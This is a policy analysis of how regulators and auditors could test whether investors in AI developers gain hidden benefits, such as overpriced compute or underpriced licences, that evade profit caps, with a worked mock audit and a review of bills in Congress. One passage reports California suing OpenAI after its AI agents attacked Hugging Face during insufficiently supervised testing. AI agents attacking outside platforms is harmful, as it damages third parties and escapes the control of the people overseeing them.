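Cloud companies also received benefits other than payments. At least one could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's weekly revenue was changing. One company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for planning data centres. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. These rights could be valuable to a company that also sells AI, but they would not count toward a profit cap.

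FTC staff found that some developers got much larger discounts than cloud companies advertised. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off certain AI machines to customers who committed for three years. The developers' discounts suggest that the investors were not overcharging them, but this evidence is not conclusive because large customers negotiate private discounts, which the study did not examine.

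Suppose computing has a list price of $100 and an advertised price of $44, and a developer pays its investor $40. Compared with the advertised price, the developer seems to be getting a $4 subsidy. But if other large customers privately pay $35, the developer is being overcharged by $5. The FTC had list and advertised prices but not the private prices, which an auditor would need for an arm's-length test.

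The public learned less than the FTC did because the law requires the agency to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Staff combined or anonymised details and blacked out many passages. Readers learn that "at least one" partnership had a particular term, but usually not which one. The report gives no rate for any revenue share and cites public sources for Microsoft's $92 billion profit cap. Staff also stated that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, according to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

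The study is also out of date. It cites press reports that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the two companies now total about 33 times as much. OpenAI recapitalised after the FTC had finished collecting documents.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and closed both. It was examining whether the partnerships amounted to mergers, so the inquiries would not have settled whether the computing was fairly priced.

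### Who can demand the contracts, and who can share them

Each authority below can compel companies to provide information, but for different purposes:

| Authority | What it can demand | Whom it can tell | Known work on owners' or insiders' deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Full text of redacted exhibits, and documents and testimony by subpoena in a formal investigation | Other authorities that agree to keep it confidential | Ten attorneys general asked it to examine OpenAI; no result announced |
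| Tax authority (IRS) | Records and testimony, including from suppliers | Very few bodies, under strict secrecy law | None public |
| State attorneys general | Records and testimony about charities or suspected breaches of state law | Generally, other law enforcement agencies | Review of OpenAI's recapitalisation |
| FTC | Answers and documents, with or without a suspected violation | Law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential | Study of three cloud partnerships |
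| Congress | Documents and testimony by committee subpoena, for a legislative purpose | Anyone, including the public | House committee's letter to Altman |

The IRS has the most experience testing whether prices are fair, but it is the agency least able to share what it finds. It could find that a contract was overpriced and still be unable to tell most other regulators. Congress's tax committees can request tax returns, but the House Oversight Committee, which is investigating Altman's investments, would need special authority from the full House. The IRS can tell state charity officials about certain actions against a nonprofit, including some proposed taxes on excess benefits, but only after it has opened a case.

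The FTC could give California the Microsoft contracts from its study if the state promised to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. There is no public evidence that it has done so. California and Delaware did coordinate their reviews of OpenAI.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so attorneys general can't use charity law to ask about its suppliers, as they can with OpenAI. They would need to suspect a breach of another law, such as consumer protection or securities law. The SEC can ask Anthropic for its redacted chip prices, but the agency's staff would check whether Anthropic had a right to withhold them, not whether they were fair.

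Regulators' recent demands for information have mostly been about safety and consumer protection. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general requested information from OpenAI, which said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects as user safety, data practices and child protection. In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards.

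California has also sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. The state can use the lawsuit to get internal documents that are relevant to the case. These would include emails about why OpenAI tested its models without enough supervision, but probably not the price it pays for Azure.

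### Will the White House accord's auditors look at owners?

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

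None of these commitments mentions payments to investors, insiders' outside companies or the price of computing. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise describes the accord's controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight as applying to frontier AI models. The auditors will therefore probably look only at safety, and they have no deadline to finish.

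A safety auditor might still read some of the relevant contracts. If a developer trains its models in an investor's data centres, the auditor may need to know who can access the machines and who must report a break-in. That could mean reading the cloud contract that also sets the price, but the auditor would have no reason to compare that price with what other customers pay.

Even if the companies widened the audits, the accord would not cover Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed it. An auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic could see what the developer pays these two suppliers, but could not use the accord to ask either one what it charges other customers.

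## What information would a regulator need?

To test whether indirect benefits have bypassed a developer's governance limits, a regulator needs the developer's records of what it paid and who approved each deal, and the supplier's records of what it charges other customers and what the service costs to provide. No US authority routinely collects both sets of records.

### The contents of the file

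| Item | Question it helps to answer | Who has it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of economic interests | Who gains if a price is wrong, and by how much? | Developer, investors, insiders | Public, except family details |
| Contracts and side letters, unredacted | What did each side promise? | Both sides | Regulator |
| Units, prices and volumes | What did the developer pay per unit, and did it need what it bought? | Both sides | Regulator |
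| Supplier's prices to other customers | What is the arm's-length price? | Supplier | Auditor |
| Supplier's costs and margin | Is the price plausible if comparables are scarce? | Supplier | Auditor |
| Ledger of credits, set-offs and payments in shares | What value moved without cash? | Both sides | Regulator |
| Running total against each limit | How close is each person to the limit? | Developer | Public |
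| Records of recusal and approval | Who chose the partner, and what did they know? | Developer | Regulator, with recusals public |

The register has to include nonvoting shares, notes, warrants and revenue shares, because rules that count only votes can miss all of them. It also has to cover stakes in the developer's partners, since an insider gains when a supplier overcharges the developer only if they own a larger share of the supplier than of the developer. Some of those stakes will be indirect. An executive who owns 20% of a family fund that owns 10% of a supplier has a 2% interest in that supplier.

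The regulator would need the investment and supply agreements together, including any side letters, which are separate agreements that add to a contract or change it. A supplier could charge a high price in the main contract and return part of it through a side letter, or charge a fair price and receive cheap shares. The regulator would struggle to notice a missing side letter, so a senior officer on each side should sign a statement that the file is complete. The regulator could then penalise a false statement without first proving that a price was unfair.

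Invoices give the price per unit, but the regulator also needs to know how much computing capacity the developer reserved and how much it used. Some gas utilities have enriched their affiliates by reserving too much pipeline capacity at ordinary prices, and a developer could do the same with computing. The regulator can compare the developer's prices with other customers' only if it also knows the terms, such as volume, contract length and who gets machines first in a shortage.

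The companies should record each amount in the ledger before offsetting it against any other. They should value credits at what other customers pay for the same computing, and shares at their price on the day of payment.

The developer should calculate the running total twice, once under the limit's own definition and once with indirect benefits added. For an ownership cap, it should also publish the share count it uses, since Amazon's stake in Anthropic exceeded its cap under one share count but not under another.

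The approval records should show who proposed the deal, who withdrew from the decision and which rival offers the directors saw. They matter even when the price is fair, because an executive might steer the developer towards a partner it would not otherwise have chosen. Reasons written down after an inquiry has begun are much weaker evidence than reasons recorded when the decision was made. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues that AI oversight in general starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

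### Who should see what

From the public items, outsiders could learn who has an interest, roughly how much money is involved and how near each person is to a limit. The auditor's conclusion should be public too, with the assumptions that most affect it. None of this requires publishing a price per GPU-hour. Hong Kong already makes listed companies announce a yearly maximum for many contracts with connected suppliers, so publishing totals is not a new burden for large companies.

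The regulator would see the contracts, invoices and ledger for the developer's own deals. It could then compare what one developer pays different suppliers, or what different developers pay the same supplier.

Only the auditor would normally see the supplier's costs and its other customers' prices. Those customers have not agreed to any governance limit, and if the regulator kept their prices on file, competitors might get them through a leak or a lawsuit. The auditor could give the regulator an anonymous range instead of individual prices, such as five contracts at $1.80 to $2.30 an hour. With so few contracts, a rival might still guess who paid what, so the range should stay out of the public report.

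Under this arrangement, the regulator has to trust the auditor on the most important number. If either company disputes the finding, the regulator should be able to inspect but not copy the auditor's working papers.

The supplier's records are the hardest to get. An attorney general who oversees a nonprofit developer has no routine access to a cloud company's other contracts. The developer could solve this by making auditor access a condition of its contract with the supplier, but a supplier with scarce chips might refuse. Access would then require a law, or an investor that had accepted the condition in return for its stake.

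### A mock audit

Suppose a developer caps an investor's total return at $10 billion, and the cap's wording includes indirect benefits. The investor has received $9.2 billion on its stake over five years. In that time it has also sold the developer 1 billion GPU-hours a year at $2.40 each and used the developer's model in its own product.

The auditor finds the same five comparable prices as in the earlier GPU example, from $1.80 to $2.30 an hour. The median is $2.00, so the investor appears to have overcharged by 40 cents an hour, or $2 billion in total.

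The auditor has no closely similar licence to compare the model licence with, so it estimates a fair fee by dividing the product's profit. The product makes $1 billion a year after routine costs, and the developer receives $200 million of that as its fee. The auditor judges that the developer's technology accounts for half the profit, which would make the fee $300 million a year too low, or $1.5 billion over five years.

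The investor disputes both findings. It argues that the buyer who paid $2.30 was the only one with guaranteed capacity, which the developer also had. It also argues that its own sales staff and customer base earned 80% of the product's profit, which makes $200 million the right fee. A second auditor accepts both arguments:

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Received on the stake | $9.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
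| Computing overcharge | ($2.40 − $2.00) × 5 billion = $2.0 billion | ($2.40 − $2.30) × 5 billion = $0.5 billion |
| Licence underpricing | $300 million × 5 = $1.5 billion | none |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Compared with the cap | $2.7 billion over | $0.3 billion under |

The investor has to win both arguments to stay under the cap. If it wins only one, the total is $11.2 billion either way.

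Before counting any indirect benefit, the investor is $800 million under the cap, or 16 cents for each of the 5 billion GPU-hours. If the licence was fairly priced, the investor is over the cap whenever the arm's-length price of computing is below $2.24 an hour. If the computing was fairly priced, the investor is over the cap whenever the licence was underpriced by more than $160 million a year, meaning the developer should have received more than 36% of the product's profit rather than 20%. An honest auditor could estimate either the computing price or the profit share as above or below its threshold.

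The supplier's contracts with the five buyers would help most in settling the computing price, because they would show which buyers had guaranteed capacity. Delivery records from a chip shortage would show whether the guarantee had any value. If the developer waited as long as everyone else, the investor's case for $2.30 is weak. The supplier's own quotes might also show the price of the guarantee. If it usually adds 10 cents an hour, the arm's-length price is nearer $2.10 and the overcharge is $1.5 billion, which puts the investor over the cap even without the licence finding. Written offers from rival clouds would be better evidence than the supplier's quotes, provided the developer asked for them before signing.

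To assess the licence, the auditor would want the forecasts each board saw before approving it, any offers from other companies, and the product's accounts. If an investor's board paper credited the model with half the product's profit, the investor would struggle to argue later that the model earned only a fifth. The auditor would also have to check whether the investor's original investment had paid for part of the licence, as Microsoft's did at OpenAI.

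Some disagreement would probably remain even with all these documents, so the developer and the investor should agree how to treat it before either knows the result. They could adopt the usual US tax rule, which would move the price to the median and give the first audit's computing figure. A gentler rule would count only the part of the price above the highest comparable price, giving the second audit's figure. The cap is so close that the choice of rule would determine whether the audit finds it exceeded.

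The wording of the cap matters just as much. If the cap counts only returns on the stake, the investor has complied at $9.2 billion, and both audits measure value that the cap never covered.

The developer's other owners can lose money even if the investor stays under the cap. The second audit finds that the developer overpaid by $500 million. If the investor is entitled to 30% of the developer's profit, fair prices would have brought it another $150 million and the other owners $350 million. The finding also reduces what the investor may still receive from $800 million to $300 million. A regulator that recorded only "under the cap" would miss both the owners' loss and the investor's smaller remaining allowance.

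### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed financial disclosure for AI companies and independent audits of them, but mostly in separate bills with different purposes.

Two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks, and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Mike Rounds, introduced the AUDIT AI Act on November 19, 2026. The bill would require public companies outside the financial sector to identify the entities and arrangements that finance their AI infrastructure, including leases and guarantees, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The SEC would decide whether to require more, such as ownership stakes, major counterparties and contractual commitments. Faisal's *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (2026) explains that the SEC would have 180 days to write the rules, and that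 companies with significant AI exposure would also have to disclose their dependence on a few computing providers and their liabilities from data licences.

If the SEC required counterparties' names, investigators could match filings much more easily. Microsoft and Alphabet might have to name the developers they supply, even when the contracts are small relative to their total revenue. OpenAI, which is not publicly listed, would become more visible through its partners' reports. However, neither account of the bill mentions unit prices, so an outsider would learn that a contract existed but could not check its pricing.

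Warner is worried about circular deals and how far losses might spread if AI investment collapsed. Former SEC commissioner Robert Jackson and former SEC chief accountant Paul Munter support the disclosure bill. Warner has said AI safety legislation comes first, so the disclosure bill may have to wait.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, want the government to collect data from lenders and investors instead. Their campaign began with a January letter asking a Treasury-led working group on AI to investigate the industry's debt (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Treasury did not confirm that it would, according to the committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). In June, the senators introduced a bill to require the data collection. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform endorsed the bill, partly because it thinks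 private funds can self-deal without regulators seeing it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* already sets out tiers of access to data. Financial companies would report their holdings of AI companies' debt and shares to the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury body that studies risks to the financial system. For debt, they would report the borrower, interest rate, term and collateral. Within a year the public would get a report on the findings, while the leaders of two congressional committees would get the unredacted data.

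The interest rates would be useful to an auditor of a governance limit. Valor's chip leases to xAI are an example, if the Office counted Valor as a financial company and the leases as debt. But Amazon's notes from Anthropic and Broadcom's chip notes would probably fall outside the bill, because neither Amazon nor Broadcom is mainly a financial firm. The bill also covers debt and shares but not supply contracts, which are the only place a computing overcharge would appear.

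The proposals for independent audits mainly concern model safety. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill released in June, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July with bipartisan support. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

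The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a September letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen (ARI, 2026). The coalition wants audits of AI models to be "both mandatory and conducted independently" and wants the government to set the safety standards. The letter does not cover payments to investors.

Congress could add the financial file to a safety-audit law with little extra legislative work, since the auditors would already have a legal right of entry. But the financial work would require different skills, because knowing how to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack doesn't qualify someone to price a computing contract.

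### Objections to mandatory reporting

Suppliers don't want other customers to use their prices in negotiations. Publishing prices might even hurt buyers, because a few large cloud companies could watch one another's prices and stop undercutting them.

Confidential filing deals with most of this, as the FTC's study of the cloud partnerships showed. Companies may still worry about leaks, given that OpenAI's accounts reached journalists this year. Keeping the other customers' prices with the auditor limits the damage a leak could do. Because the public has to accept a conclusion it cannot check, the auditor's identity and independence matter more.

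Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. According to PYMNTS, AI companies have resisted disclosing their training data partly because they would have to identify tens of millions of works. They have far fewer contracts with investors and insiders, and they already have copies. If the audit cost Anthropic $10 million a year for ten years, the total would be about 0.04% of its $279 billion in minimum commitments to three cloud companies, so preventing an overcharge of that size would pay for the audit. A startup that spends $50 million a year on computing could not justify the same bill.

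Thresholds can exempt small companies. The Warren and Blumenthal bill would let the government exempt banks with less than $10 billion of assets and other financial companies with less than $500 million of exposure to AI. A single high threshold would suit investors' supply contracts but not insiders' deals. Google's data licence with Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and a similar contract with a company part-owned by an executive would fall below a $500 million threshold. A regulator could use the high threshold for investors and keep the SEC's existing $120,000 threshold for insiders. It should count all contracts with the same partner together so that companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large contract into small ones.

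Auditors can also save money by testing a random sample of the smaller contracts:

**Chance of finding at least one mispriced contract = 1 − (1 − share mispriced)ⁿ, for a sample of n contracts**

If 10% of a large set of contracts are mispriced, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one contract in 200 is mispriced, the chance is about 10%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect widespread overpaying but will probably miss a single favour to an insider. Auditors should check every contract in which an insider has a stake and sample the rest.

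The shortage of comparables is the most serious of these objections, as the mock audit shows. If more developers filed their contracts, auditors would have more prices to compare, although many developers buy from their own shareholders. Developers can also create evidence by asking unconnected suppliers for bids before they sign.

Putting the burden of proof on the supplier would also help, because the supplier knows what it charges others. The regulator could treat any price above the median as an overcharge unless the supplier produced evidence to justify it. This is reasonable for computing, where such evidence exists, but it would be harsh for a licence to a frontier model, because an honest investor might have none. For licences, the developer and the investor could instead agree a value at the start and count any shortfall in the fee towards the cap. The agreed value would often be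 wrong, but neither side could change it later to suit itself.

Some investors might refuse these terms, much as Britain's cap on dividends per share discouraged investment in community interest companies. Confidential filing would not reassure an investor who had expected to earn more than the cap through supply contracts. That investor would probably ask for a higher cap, which would be an improvement because everyone could then see the return it required. For a supplier that charges fair prices, the rules would add paperwork and some risk of a mistaken finding, which could matter a great deal to an investor close to its cap.

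A reporting duty that applied only to developers with governance limits would punish them for having limits, and some might drop their limits in response. Congress could avoid this by applying the duty to every developer above a certain size. The reports would still be useful where there is no cap. For example, reports from Elon Musk's companies would help other shareholders see whether contracts between the companies had moved value away from those shareholders.

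### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own safety auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both comply even if their audits differed greatly in quality. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. The government's AI task force could define them. Stan reports that one of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who sat on the FTC when it published its study of the cloud partnerships.

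Letting a developer choose the firm that audits its suppliers' prices may be unsafe, even though the developer loses money from any overcharge. Its managers may need a supplier's money in the next funding round, or own part of that supplier. The investor has an even clearer interest in a lenient auditor.

The choice of auditor would be better left to whoever the limit protects. At OpenAI, that could mean the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, and at Anthropic, the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. A regulator could first approve a list of qualified firms, which would prevent a weak choice without giving a hostile official complete control. The auditor would also need a fixed term, and the developer should not be able to dismiss it early without the regulator's consent.

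The for-profit company should pay for the audit, whoever chooses the auditor. If OpenAI's for-profit company paid $10 million for an audit, the Foundation would bear about $2.6 million through its shares and Microsoft about $2.7 million. If the Foundation paid, it would bear the full $10 million to protect its own rights. California's agreement with OpenAI has this flaw, because the Foundation pays for the attorney general's outside experts. An investor found to have exceeded a limit could reimburse the company, but the auditor's fee should be the same whatever the audit finds.

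Desai recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before starting and face independent quality reviews. For a price audit, the regulator could compare those relationships with the register of economic interests and exclude any firm that earned a large part of its income from a listed investor. That might rule out several of the biggest accounting firms, which have the most experience with transfer pricing. The regulator could then have an accounting firm check the ledger and an economist with no ties to either company choose the comparables.
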